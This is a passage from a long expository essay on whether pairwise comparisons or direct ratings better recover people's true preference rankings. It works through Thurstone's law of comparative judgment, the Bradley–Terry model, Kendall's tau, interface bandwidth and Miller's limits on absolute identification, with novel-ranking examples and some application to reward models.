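# Pairwise comparison or direct rating: recovering true preference rankings through a limited interface

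## What is being measured, and the two ways of asking

Pairwise comparison and direct rating are two ways to find out how people rank a set of things. In a pairwise comparison, a person says which of two items she prefers, or which has more of some quality. In a direct rating, she scores a single item on a scale, such as 1 to 5 or 0 to 100. Psychologists, teachers, survey researchers and designers of recommender systems use both formats. Companies that train AI systems now collect such judgements to build reward models, which predict how much people would like a system's output. All of these users have to infer the ranking from people's answers because they can't observe it directly.

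Suppose a reader finished five novels this year and likes them in the order A, B, C, D, E. A researcher shows her each of the ten possible pairs and asks which novel she liked more. Nine of her answers match her order, but B and C are close, and she picks C. The researcher counts the wins for each novel: four for A, three for C, two for B, one for D, and none for E. The recovered order is therefore A, C, B, D, E.

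A second researcher asks the same reader to score each novel from 1 to 5. She gives A a 5, B and C a 4 each, D a 3 and E a 2. This takes five answers instead of ten, and no novel scores higher than one she likes better. But B and C tie, so the scores don't show which of the two she prefers. The scores do give some indication of preference strength, or how much more she likes one novel than another. The win counts don't, because they would have been the same if she had loved A and loathed the other four.

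The number of items on screen is a poor guide to whether an interface collects ratings or comparisons. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) classify interfaces both by how many options they show and by whether an answer attaches a value to an item or only places items relative to one another. On their scheme, an interface collects ratings if it shows two designs and asks how far apart they are, or shows four animations and asks how close each comes to what the user had in mind. Rating items one at a time can also involve comparison, since a reader who scores novels one after another will remember the last one. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) acknowledges this, but reserves "relative" for judgements that explicitly contrast items in a shared context.

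### The true ranking

Both researchers assumed that the reader had a ranking to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, such as preferring X to Y. Preferences form a ranking only if they are complete, so that for any two items the person prefers one or holds them equal, and transitive, so that liking A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, means liking A at least as much as C. People's preferences can fail to meet either condition. A person can fill some gaps by thinking the matter over, but others could be filled in several ways or never. For example, someone asked whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct may have no answer, but an interface with only two buttons will record one anyway.

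Even where an order exists, a hurried answer can miss it. Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* distinguishes a person's actual preferences, which show in what he does and says, from his informed preferences, which he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. In Harsanyi's example, Ron has pneumonia and wants medicine B because he wrongly believes it works better than medicine A, so his informed preference is for A. Harsanyi also sets aside preferences that people profess because they think them fashionable. One person's true preference ranking is therefore the order she would consistently give if she had time to reflect and knew the facts about the items.

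Harsanyi acknowledged that informed preferences, defined this way, are theoretical constructs that nobody can observe, so experimenters use substitutes. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) used some tasks with a known answer, such as judging the areas of circles, and for tasks without one they checked how often people disagreed with each other. Both substitutes are imperfect, because a format that works well for circles may not work as well for novels, and people who share a mistake will agree with each other.

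*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI training. Its target is a "deliberative reward", the value a person would assign after processing all the relevant information under the criterion the data collector intends. Unlike Harsanyi's standard, which depends only on the person answering, this one also depends on what the data collector wants judged. For example, a reader asked which of two novels is better written may need to set aside which one she enjoyed more.

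The meaning of "true ranking" changes when there is more than one person. One natural definition is the order of average preference. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for each item, representing how much the user values it, and judge items by their mean utility. Suppose two of three readers value novel X at 0.6 and novel Y at 0.5, while the third values X at 0.1 and Y at 0.9. The means are about 0.43 for X and 0.63 for Y, so Y ranks first even though two of the three readers prefer X. The calculation also makes the strong assumption that one reader's 0.6 means the same as another's.

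Other rules for combining people's preferences would give other rankings. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), the usual methods of training AI on human feedback treat conflicting answers as noisy observations of one common truth. When people really do disagree, fitting a single set of scores settles the disagreement by a rule that somebody chose, perhaps without noticing.

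### Noise, bias and scale use

The reader's odd answer about B and C could have come about in two ways, and the difference matters for what the researcher should do next. It may be response noise, the random variation in answers when the same person judges the same items again. Say she picks B over C 60% of the time. One question then gives the wrong order 40% of the time. If the researcher could ask 25 times and take the majority, with each answer independent of the last, the chance of a wrong result would fall to about 15%, and with 101 questions to about 2%. (Real people remember what they said, so in practice the extra answers usually come from similar pairs or other people.)

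It may instead be response bias, a systematic shift that does not average out with more judgements. Perhaps C's handsome cover leads her to pick B only 40% of the time. By the same arithmetic, the researcher then has about a 98% chance of getting the wrong order after 101 questions, and will be very confident in it. If the reader instead favours whichever novel appears on the left, the researcher can cancel the effect by swapping the sides on half the questions. Swapping sides cannot remove a bias that comes from a feature of the item, such as its cover. Models that treat answers as noisy readings of a latent score, an unobserved value for each item, allow for noise but absorb this kind of bias into the score.

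Scale use is the way a particular rater maps preferences to numbers. A lenient rater might give the five novels 95, 90, 88, 80 and 70 out of 100, and a harsh one 60, 50, 45, 30 and 10. Neither has made an error, and each set of scores yields the correct order. But if the lenient rater has read only D and E, and the harsh one only A, B and C, their pooled scores give the order D, E, A, B, C. One person can produce a milder version of this problem by growing stricter over an afternoon. Shah and colleagues list such drifting standards, along with inflated and conservative scoring, among the calibration problems that comparisons avoid. Comparisons avoid them because a rater who is harsh on both novels in a pair can still say which is better.

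### How close is a recovered order?

The usual measure of rank accuracy is Kendall's tau, which the statistician Maurice Kendall introduced in 1938. It looks at every possible pair of items and asks whether the recovered order places the two the same way round as the true order. With no ties,

tau = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

The first researcher recovered A, C, B, D, E when the truth was A, B, C, D, E. Only B and C are swapped, so nine pairs are right and one is wrong, and tau is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. A perfect match scores 1, a complete reversal −1, and a random order 0 on average. Some studies instead report the share of pairs in the right order, here 90%. Tau is twice that share minus one, so 75% of pairs right is a tau of only 0.5, and a reader who confuses the two measures will badly misjudge a result.

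The pooled order D, E, A, B, C from the two mismatched raters has six pairs wrong and four right, for a tau of −0.2, slightly worse than a random order would score on average. The second researcher's scores, with B and C tied, have nine pairs right, none wrong and one undecided. The same formula gives them 0.9, though a common variant of tau that corrects for ties gives a slightly higher value.

Tau weights all pairs equally. Swapping the two best novels lowers it as much as swapping the two worst, and swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers it by the same amount whether the reader likes them almost equally or strongly prefers one. A high tau may therefore be of little use to someone who only wants the best item.

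### Interface bandwidth

How well either researcher can do depends on interface bandwidth, which is how much information about a person's preferences an interface carries per judgement or per second. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. A yes/no answer carries less on average when one answer is more likely, because the researcher could often have guessed it. If the probability of a yes is p, the average information is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which peaks at one bit when p is 0.5 and drops to about 0.47 when p is 0.9.

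Five novels have 120 possible orders, so identifying one takes log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits, if all orders are equally likely. A choice between two novels gives at most one bit, so a researcher who asks only for choices needs at least seven questions to guarantee the full order, even from a reader who never errs. Asking such a reader about all ten pairs is more than enough because some answers follow from others. If she puts A above B and B above C, the researcher already knows she will put A above C.

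Three things limit bandwidth, and the simplest is the set of answers the interface allows. Two buttons can convey at most one bit per answer. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines comparative feedback with a third possible answer, "equal", which raises the ceiling to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The same paper's ratings from 1 to 10 have a ceiling of about 3.3 bits, and a scale with 100 values could in principle carry 6.6. A person who cannot tell a 71 from a 74 conveys less than that, so the number of bits a real rating carries has to be measured.

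Time is another limit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a choice takes three seconds and conveys 0.6 bits, while a rating takes eight seconds and conveys 1.2 bits. The rating conveys twice as much per judgement, but the choice conveys more per second (0.2 bits against 0.15). Much of the disagreement over which method is better comes from people using different rates, some per judgement and others per second.

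The hardest limit to see from outside is the attention the person can give. Someone who clicks at random produces a full bit of unpredictability with every click and no information at all about her preferences, which is why Xing insists that the entropy of an answer (its unpredictability, in bits) is not its information content. Xing models a choice through its log odds, the logarithm of the chance of picking one item divided by the chance of picking the other:

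log odds = default + attention × true difference.

The default stands for whatever pushes the answer regardless of merit, such as position or habit. If the default is zero, the true difference between two items is 2, and attention is 1, the better item wins about 88% of the time. If attention drops to 0.1, it wins 55% of the time. But two items that differ by only 0.2, judged with full attention, also split 55 to 45, so the researcher cannot tell from the answers alone whether a pair is nearly equal or has a large difference that is hard to notice. If the inattentive case also has a default of −0.5 against the better item, that item wins only 43% of the time. Low attention has let the bias decide the result, and collecting more answers will only confirm the error.

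### Where the two sides part

People who favour pairwise comparison argue that it is easier to say which of two items is better than to score either one, and that the answers are more reliable. They conclude that comparisons recover the ranking with less error, and avoid the confusion caused by people using rating scales differently. Supporters of direct rating respond that a score gives more information than a choice, including how much better one item is, and that the scores can still be sorted into a ranking.

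Neither claim is obviously true. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* says that researchers assume comparing is easier than rating, and we can rely on the point about sorting scores only if people compare two things by first scoring each in their heads. The disagreement comes down to five questions.

1. Does a person put two items in the wrong order less often when she chooses between them than when she scores each one?
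2. For the same amount of a person's time, which format recovers the more accurate order? Speed per answer does not settle this, because 50 items need only 50 ratings but form 1,225 pairs, and a researcher who asks about a fraction of the pairs has to infer the rest.
3. When an interface is narrow or distracting, does the damage take the form of noise, which more answers can repair, or of bias, which they cannot?
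4. Does the format change the preference itself? If people reliably put one item first when choosing and another first when scoring, a researcher has to say which order counts as the true one before asking which format recovers it.
5. What can comparisons not reveal, however many of them a researcher collects? Preference strength is the main suspect, and group averages depend on it. If each of the three readers above always picks the novel she values more, X beats Y by two votes to one every time, and the votes contain no sign that Y has the higher average.

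## How comparisons are turned into a scale: Thurstone and Bradley–Terry

The win counts for the five novels ranked them but didn't show how far apart they were. Repeated comparisons can also show distances, as long as people sometimes change their answers. If a reader picks A over D 95% of the time and B over C only 60% of the time, A and D are probably further apart in her estimation than B and C. Thurstone's law of comparative judgment and the Bradley–Terry model are the two standard ways to turn such percentages into latent scores.

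### The law of comparative judgment

The psychologist Louis Thurstone stated the law in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) and derived it in a companion paper, *Psychophysical Analysis*. He started from the noise in people's responses and inferred that the impression made by an item, such as a specimen of handwriting, must vary from one occasion to the next. He called this impression a "discriminal process", a term chosen to leave open whether it was mental or physiological.

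The derivation takes four steps.

1. Each time a person looks at item 1, it evokes an impression somewhere on a line that runs from less to more of the quality in question. Over many occasions these impressions follow a normal distribution with mean S₁ and standard deviation σ₁. The mean is the item's latent score. The standard deviation is large for items that are hard to judge, such as handwriting in an unfamiliar script.
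2. The person looks at items 1 and 2 together and picks whichever makes the larger impression. So she picks item 1 whenever its impression minus that of item 2 is above zero.
3. That difference also follows a normal distribution. Its mean is S₁ − S₂ and its standard deviation is √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂), where r is the correlation between the two impressions on the same occasion.
4. The chance that she picks item 1 is the share of this distribution that lies above zero, which is Φ((S₁ − S₂) / standard deviation). Φ is the normal distribution function, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point.

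A researcher knows the percentage and wants the scores, so she runs the last step backwards. Let x₁₂ be the normal deviate of the observed proportion, meaning the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the curve below it. The law is then

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

A 50% split has a deviate of 0, so the two items have the same score. An 84% split has a deviate of about 1, so the two scores are about one standard deviation of the difference apart.

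Thurstone saw two opposite influences on the correlation r. A judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both items, which makes r positive. But a very fine item can make its neighbour look worse by contrast, which makes r negative. If two items are half a unit apart and each has a standard deviation of 1, the better one wins 64% of the time when r is 0 and 69% when r is 0.5, because the shared mood cancels out of the difference.

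For a single judge, Thurstone defines the scale as the spacing of the items that makes the judge's impressions normally distributed, rather than assuming that they are. The definition can still fail, because one spacing has to work for all the items at once. When the data come from a group in which each person answers once, he accepts that normality is an assumption, and that it is safe only if the group isn't split by prejudices for or against some feature of the items.

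### From the general law to Case V

The full formula has too many unknowns to be usable. With n items there are n scores, n standard deviations and a separate correlation for every pair, but only one observed proportion per pair. Thurstone therefore set out five cases with progressively stronger assumptions.

Case I keeps the full formula for a single judge but uses one correlation for all pairs. One item's score serves as the zero point and its standard deviation as the unit, which leaves 2n − 1 unknowns. The smallest solvable problem has five items, with nine unknowns and ten proportions. Case II applies the same formula to a group of judges. Case III sets the correlation to zero, which brings the minimum down to four items. Case IV adds that the standard deviations are similar, so that 0.707(σ₁ + σ₂) can replace the square root. Case V makes them all equal. With the common standard deviation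 as the unit, the law becomes

S₁ − S₂ = √2 · x₁₂.

Although Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling" and thought Case IV would prove the most useful, Case V became the popular one. It assumes that the correlations are zero, but Mosteller (1951) showed in *Remarks on the Method of Paired Comparisons* that they only need to be equal. The square root is then σ√(2(1 − r)) for every pair, so the correlation changes only the unit of the scale.

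### A worked example

Suppose a reader prefers novel A to B 70% of the time, B to C 65% of the time, and A to C 80% of the time. The normal deviates are 0.524, 0.385 and 0.842. For each novel, the researcher averages its deviates against all three novels, counting 0 for the novel against itself and reversing the sign where the novel is the less preferred of the two:

- A: (0 + 0.524 + 0.842) / 3 = 0.455
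- B: (−0.524 + 0 + 0.385) / 3 = −0.046
- C: (−0.842 − 0.385 + 0) / 3 = −0.409

The unit of these scores is the standard deviation of a difference. Multiplying the scores by 1.414 would convert them to Thurstone's unit without changing their relative spacing.

The method averages the deviates because the three are slightly inconsistent. The steps from A to B and from B to C add up to 0.909, but the direct comparison of A with C gives 0.842, so no set of scores can match all three. Mosteller showed that the row averages are the least-squares solution, meaning that they minimize the sum of squared differences between the deviates and the score gaps. The researcher checks the fit by converting the gaps back into percentages.

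| Pair | Observed | Gap between fitted scores | Percentage implied by the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 0.502 | 69.2% |
| B over C | 65% | 0.363 | 64.2% |
| A over C | 80% | 0.864 | 80.6% |

Every fitted percentage is within a point of the observed one, and the gap between A and B is about 1.4 times the gap between B and C. This close fit is weak evidence for the model, because three novels have only two independent gaps, and fitting two numbers to three percentages leaves one check on the model. Ten novels would have 45 percentages and nine independent gaps, which would leave 36 checks.

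### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a positive strength π and sets the chance that item i beats item j at πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. If λ is the logarithm of π, the same model says that

log(chance i wins / chance j wins) = λᵢ − λⱼ.

The Bradley–Terry model differs from Case V only in using a logistic curve instead of a normal one. Ernst Zermelo devised it for chess in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*).

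In the example, the log odds are 0.847, 0.619 and 1.386. Averaging the rows gives scores of 0.745, −0.076 and −0.668, which imply percentages of 69.4, 64.4 and 80.4. The scores are larger than before only because the unit is different. The gap between A and B is again about 1.4 times the gap between B and C.

Under this model, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. The odds for A over B are 7 to 3, and for B over C they are 13 to 7, so the odds for A over C should be 13 to 3, or a probability of 81%. The researcher would predict this if the reader had never compared A with C. Hamilton and colleagues show that the multiplication rule, which I. J. Good proposed in 1955, is alone enough to derive the model.

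The Bradley–Terry model also follows from the choice axiom that the psychologist Duncan Luce published in 1959, when the axiom is applied to sets of two. It implies that when people choose one item from a set, each item's chance is proportional to its strength, so the ratio between two items' chances doesn't depend on what else is on offer. This is less plausible for larger sets. If a shopper is equally likely to buy a novel or a cookbook, and the shop adds a second edition of the novel that is just as attractive as the first, Luce's axiom implies that the cookbook's chance drops from a half to a third. But most shoppers would presumably still decide between the novel and the cookbook first. Pairwise data avoid this problem because each comparison has only two options.

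The Bradley–Terry model can also be derived from Thurstone's idea of competing impressions. Hamilton and colleagues describe an argument by Thompson and Singh (1967), in which an impression is made up of many small stimuli. If the impression is the average of the stimuli, it is approximately normal, which gives Thurstone's model. If it is the strongest stimulus, it typically follows a skewed curve called the Gumbel distribution, and the difference between two such impressions follows the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model.

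Comparisons are a poor way to find out which of the two models is right. Thurstone expected that only one shape of distribution would give a consistent scale, and said that demonstrating this might be the most fundamental discovery in psychological measurement. But Hamilton and colleagues report that in practice the two models usually fit the data almost equally well. They differ mainly at the extremes. A 99% win rate represents 4.4 times the distance of a 70% win rate under Thurstone's model, and 5.4 times under Bradley–Terry. The choice of model therefore rarely changes the order of the items, but it does change the estimated distances between items that are far apart.

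### Fitting scores by maximum likelihood

Averaging rows gives every percentage the same weight, which Thurstone himself objected to. With 100 answers per pair, changing one answer can lower a win rate from 99% to 98%, which shifts its deviate by 0.27, or from 55% to 54%, which shifts it by only 0.025. Averaging also fails if some pairs are missing or if a win rate is 100%, because the deviate is then infinite. *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data* (Tsukida and Gupta, 2011) describes maximum likelihood and Bayesian methods as alternatives to least squares. The Bayesian methods combine the answers with a prior assumption about the scores.

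Maximum likelihood means choosing the scores that make the observed answers as probable as possible. If wᵢⱼ is the number of times people preferred i to j, and pᵢⱼ is the chance of that answer given the scores, the researcher picks the scores that maximise

Σ (wᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ log pⱼᵢ), summed over all pairs.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the maximum-likelihood scores make each item's expected number of wins equal its actual number. Suppose each percentage in the example came from 100 answers, so that A has 150 wins, B has 95 and C has 55. The scores are then 0.747, −0.076 and −0.672. They imply that A beats B 69.5% of the time, B beats C 64.5% of the time and A beats C 80.5% of the time, so A's expected wins are 69.5 + 80.5 = 150.

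If a researcher asks about every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry order is the same as the order of the win counts. An item with a higher score has a better chance against every opponent, so it also has more expected wins. The model then adds distances between items but doesn't change their ranking. It is useful for ranking when some items have faced stronger opponents than others, which makes raw win counts unfair.

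No formula gives the scores directly, so a computer finds them by repeated approximation. Zermelo's method starts with equal strengths. On each pass, it divides each item's wins by a total that depends on its opponents' current strengths, and the result becomes the item's new strength. In the example, the first pass gives strengths of 1.5, 0.95 and 0.55, and later passes spread them further apart until they settle. According to *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026), this was historically the standard method, but a variant from the same family is usually much faster.

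The same likelihood is widely used to train reward models. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the score comes from a language model whose final layer outputs a single number. Because a reward model computes the score from the text, it can score new responses, whereas fitting a separate score for each novel gives no information about a novel that nobody compared.

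### Why distances need noise

If a reader always picks A over B, B over C and A over C, scores of 3, 2 and 1 fit her answers, and so do scores of 100, 2 and 1. Repeating the questions won't show which set is closer to the truth. When her choices vary, how often she picks the lower-scored item shows how much the two items' distributions of impressions overlap, and the overlap depends on the distance between them. This noise makes the order harder to find, but it is also the only source of information about distances.

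As a result, the scale's unit is the amount of noise in the judgments. Thurstone suggested that practice makes people better at telling two lights apart without making either look brighter. If two items are half a unit apart and each has a standard deviation of 1, the better one wins 64% of the time. If practice halves the standard deviations, it wins 76% of the time, and a researcher who uses the noise as her unit will report that the gap has doubled. A careful reader and a careless one can therefore feel the same about two novels but get different distances between them. Xing's model of attention has the same ambiguity.

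The zero point is arbitrary as well. Adding 10 to every score leaves the differences unchanged, so both sets of scores predict the same pairwise answers. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, points out that two people can give identical answers even though one likes all the items and the other dislikes them all. Researchers fix the zero point by convention, either making the scores sum to zero or setting one item's score to zero. Neither convention shows whether anyone likes the items.

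### Items that always win and items that never meet

The first researcher's data on the five novels have no maximum-likelihood scores, even though they contain one answer for each of the ten pairs and no contradictions. A won all four of its comparisons, so raising its score always makes the answers more probable, and the estimate grows without limit. Every gap between novels also grows without limit, because no novel lost to one below it in the recovered order. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe the symptom as fitted probabilities of exactly 0 or 1.

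Lester Ford gave the exact condition for finite scores in 1957. However the items are divided into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten an item in the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) describes this condition using a network with an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison. Finite, unique scores exist only if one can follow the arrows from any item to any other. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) notes that Thurstone's model, which uses a normal curve instead, has the same problem.

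The simplest fix is to add a small number of imaginary wins to both sides of every pair. Suppose A beat B ten times out of ten. Adding half a win to each side makes the odds 21 to 1 and the log odds about 3.0. Adding a tenth of a win makes the odds 101 to 1 and the log odds about 4.6. A comes first either way, but the distance between them depends mostly on what the researcher added. Cattelan mentions the more principled option of penalising extreme scores when maximising the likelihood, but the researcher must still decide what counts as too extreme.

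More data help only slowly. Win rates of 99% and 99.9% correspond to log odds of 4.6 and 6.9, but in 100 answers a researcher would expect one upset at the first rate and usually see none at the second. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) prove more generally that the worst-case error in estimating the true scores has no limit if there is no limit on how far apart those scores can be.

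A different problem arises when the comparison graph is disconnected. Suppose readers compare novels with novels and cookbooks with cookbooks, but never a novel with a cookbook. Raising every cookbook's score by 10 wouldn't change the prediction for any pair that readers judged, so the data can't place the cookbooks relative to the novels. Every two items need a chain of comparisons connecting them. Comparing one novel with one cookbook would connect the two groups, but their relative position would then depend on that single pair.

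A connected graph is necessary but not sufficient, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) emphasises. The five novels had every possible link and still failed Ford's condition. A researcher can make sure that the graph is connected before she starts, but she can only check Ford's condition once the answers are in. (Which pairs she should choose is a question about accuracy per minute, and comes later.)

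### Testing the model on real data

The general test is to compare the percentages that the scores imply with the observed ones. In Cattelan's running example, researchers asked 303 students in Vienna which university they would prefer for a period abroad, for every pair from a list of six. Splitting the "no preference" answers evenly, she obtains Thurstone scores of 0.98 for London, 0.56 for Paris, 0.333 for Barcelona, 0.325 for St. Gallen, 0.24 for Milan and 0 for Stockholm. These scores imply that London beats Paris 66% of the time, which matches the observed figure. All fifteen implied percentages fall within 3.5 points of the observed ones, and the sampling error on most of the observed ones is nearly 3 points. This is real evidence for the model, because it fits fifteen percentages using only the five gaps between adjacent scores.

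The scores put Barcelona slightly above St. Gallen, even though 144 students preferred St. Gallen and only 134 preferred Barcelona. Barcelona ranks higher because it did better against Stockholm. If the model is right that all six universities lie on a single scale, the other comparisons are useful evidence about these two. If students compare Barcelona and St. Gallen in some way particular to that pair, the direct vote is the better guide, though here the difference is too small to matter.

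A researcher can judge whether a misfit is too large to be chance by simulating many experiments in which the model is true and measuring the misfit in each. *Louis Leon Thurstone in Monte Carlo* uses simulation to put error bars on Case V scales, and reports that some people had abandoned the method because it lacked them. But a small sample will rarely reveal that a model is wrong. In the three-novel example, the Bradley–Terry model's half-point misfit would become statistically significant only with about 9,000 answers per pair.

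### Equal variances

Thurstone proposed a check for Case V. The experimenter compares every other item with two standards, A and B, then plots each item's deviate against A on one axis and its deviate against B on the other. If all the impressions are normal with equal standard deviations, the two deviates differ by a constant, so the points fall on a straight line with a slope of 1. A different slope means the standard deviations are unequal, and a curve means the impressions aren't normal. Thurstone said that a straight line "proves" normality, which is too strong, because logistic noise gives an almost equally straight line over the usual range of percentages.

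Unequal standard deviations distort the distances first. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone imagines three specimens, A, B and C, each with a standard deviation 1.5 times that of the one before. He places them so that B beats A 71% of the time and C beats B 71% of the time. Case V treats the two gaps as equal, but the gap between B and C is actually 1.5 times the gap between A and B. C would beat A about 85% of the time, and a Case V scale with B exactly halfway still comes within about one point of all three percentages. The three-novel example fits about as well, so its fit can't show that the standard deviations were equal.

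The order is safer. In Thurstone's general model, the item with the higher score wins more than half the time whatever the standard deviations are, so the direct majority for each pair is right in the long run. The fitted order can still be wrong, because each item's fitted score also depends on its comparisons with other items. Suppose X has a true score of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 3, while Y scores 0 and Z scores −2, each with a standard deviation of 1. X beats Y 53% of the time. But because of X's larger standard deviation, it beats Z only 76% of the time, whereas Y beats Z 92% of the time, and the Case V averages put Y first. Checking the fit against the data reveals the error, since those averages imply that X should beat Y only 42% of the time.

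Some departures from Case V's assumptions make no difference to the choices. Cattelan gives an example with three items whose impressions have variances of 0.75, 1.5 and 1.25 and are partly correlated. They produce the same choices as three uncorrelated items with variances of 1, because in both cases the variance of the difference is 2 for every pair. Case V requires only equal noise in every difference, and we can't tell from pairwise answers whether the stricter assumptions behind it are true.

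### Independent answers

The likelihood formula treats every answer as independent evidence, which is rarely true when one person answers many questions, because her tastes and habits affect all of them. Suppose ten people each judge the same pair ten times and never change their minds. The researcher has 100 answers but only ten people's worth of information, so the standard error of the win rate is up to 16 percentage points rather than the 5 she would calculate. She can check for this problem by repeating a question to some people later and seeing whether they give the same answer more often than the fitted percentages predict. She can also fit a model in which each person has her own deviations from the average scores. Cattelan reviews several models of this kind.

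If everyone judges every pair, ignoring the dependence does little harm to the estimated order but makes the researcher far too sure of it. If some people judge only some of the pairs, their personal tastes can also shift the estimated positions of the items they judged. In either case, the distances are harder to interpret, because a 70% win rate may mean that everyone wavers between the two items or that 70% of people always prefer the winner. Pooled comparisons can't distinguish these possibilities, which matters a good deal for group averages.

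### One dimension and stochastic transitivity

Both models place all the items on a single line, and this has consequences that a researcher can test. Suppose people prefer A to B at least half the time, and B to C at least half the time. Cattelan lists three conditions, from the least to the most demanding:

- Weak stochastic transitivity: people prefer A to C at least half the time.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity: A beats C at least as often as in the closer of the other two contests.
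- Strong stochastic transitivity: A beats C at least as often as in the more lopsided of the two.

Case V and Bradley–Terry both imply the strong condition, because the gap between A and C can't be smaller than either of the gaps that make it up. The students' answers meet the weak condition for every trio but narrowly fail the other two conditions for one: St. Gallen beat Barcelona with 52%, Barcelona beat Milan with 55%, and St. Gallen beat Milan with 51%. The sampling errors are about 3 points, so this is no reason to reject the model.

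A single person's contradictions are even weaker evidence. In the three-novel example, a reader who answers each question once will give circular answers (A over B, B over C, C over A, or the reverse) 17.5% of the time purely because of noise. Hamilton and colleagues note that under the Bradley–Terry model the two directions are equally likely, so a clear excess of one over the other suggests a systematic cause.

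Choices can violate strong transitivity and still be consistent with a single order. Suppose a tenant likes two flats, P and Q, equally, and P is also offered with a free parking space. She picks P with parking over plain P about 99% of the time, since any doubts about the flat apply to both. But her choice between P with parking and Q is still close to even, whereas strong transitivity would require P with parking to win at least 99% of the time. Thurstone's general law can fit these choices, because a correlation near 1 between the two versions of P makes even a tiny difference easy to detect. Under Case V, a 99% preference always implies a large gap, so the fitted scale places plain P well below Q, although the tenant likes them equally. The distances are therefore badly wrong, and so is the order of P and Q, even though weak transitivity holds.

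If weak transitivity fails, there may be no order to recover. Suppose a reader judges novels on plot, prose and humour, and tends to pick whichever is better on two of the three. A beats B on plot and humour, B beats C on plot and prose, and C beats A on prose and humour. If the favourite in each pair wins 70% of the time, the Bradley–Terry scores are all equal, so the model predicts 50% for every pair. Each prediction is off by 20 percentage points, and more data won't reduce the error. Cattelan describes a version of the model that gives each item a position on a plane instead of a line. It can represent a cycle like this one, but it no longer produces a ranking.

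## The case for pairwise comparison

The argument for pairwise comparison has three premises:

1. People judge the difference between two things more accurately than the level of one thing on its own.
2. People who agree about a set of items still use rating scales differently.
3. Someone who compares two items needs neither a remembered standard nor a scale that she shares with other raters.

If the first premise is true, comparisons contain less response noise. The other two premises imply that comparisons avoid a kind of bias, and would support using pairwise comparison even if people were no better at judging differences than levels.

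### Levels and differences

The main evidence for the first premise comes from experiments on absolute identification. The experimenter takes a set of tones that differ only in pitch, numbers them from low to high, and plays them one at a time. The listener has to give each tone's number. The psychologist George Miller reviewed these experiments in *The Magical Number Seven* (1956) and reported how many bits of information the answers carried about the tones.

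Listeners never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but they often made mistakes with five or more. With 14 tones, perfect answers would have carried 3.8 bits. The actual figure levelled off at about 2.5 bits, which is equivalent to identifying six tones without error. Miller's figures for other qualities are similar:

| Quality judged | Limit in bits | Items identified without error |
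|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 2.5 | about 6 |
| Loudness | 2.3 | about 5 |
| Saltiness | 1.9 | about 4 |
| Position of a pointer on a line | 3.25 | about 10 |

Spreading the tones over a much wider range of frequencies barely raised the limit, and allowing more answers didn't raise it. In the pointer experiment, people who could give any number from 0 to 100 conveyed about as much information as people who could give only the positions the experimenter used. Both groups conveyed only about half of 6.6 bits, the most a 100-point scale can convey.

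The limit is surprising because people can easily tell the same items apart in pairs. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) describes an experiment in which people identified items 5 and 6 of a series almost perfectly when those were the only two in the set, but did much worse on them in a larger set. The paper also reports that people's estimates of magnitude typically vary about a hundred times as much as their judgements of whether two stimuli differ. Miller put relative judgement first in his list of ways around the limit.

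Stewart and colleagues explain the gap by proposing that people never judge the level at all. In their relative judgement model, a listener compares each tone with the one before and works out a number from there:

answer = last correct answer + (judged difference / size of one step) + noise.

If the experimenter has just told a listener that the last tone was number 4, and the new one sounds about two steps higher, she answers 6. The noise comes from turning the difference into a number, not from hearing the tone, which would explain why spreading the tones out hardly improves accuracy. Some of the evidence comes from a simpler task, in which people sorted tones into two groups, low and high. They were accurate only when a comparison with the previous tone settled the answer, for instance when a tone was lower than one they already knew to be in the low group. If they had been able to remember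 where the boundary lay, they would have found the whole task very easy.

If this model is right, a rating is also a comparison, but with an item that is no longer on display, whereas a pairwise interface shows both items. Novels would also be harder to rate than tones, because nobody tells a reader the correct score for the last novel. If she starts from her own last score instead, any error in that score carries over to the next one.

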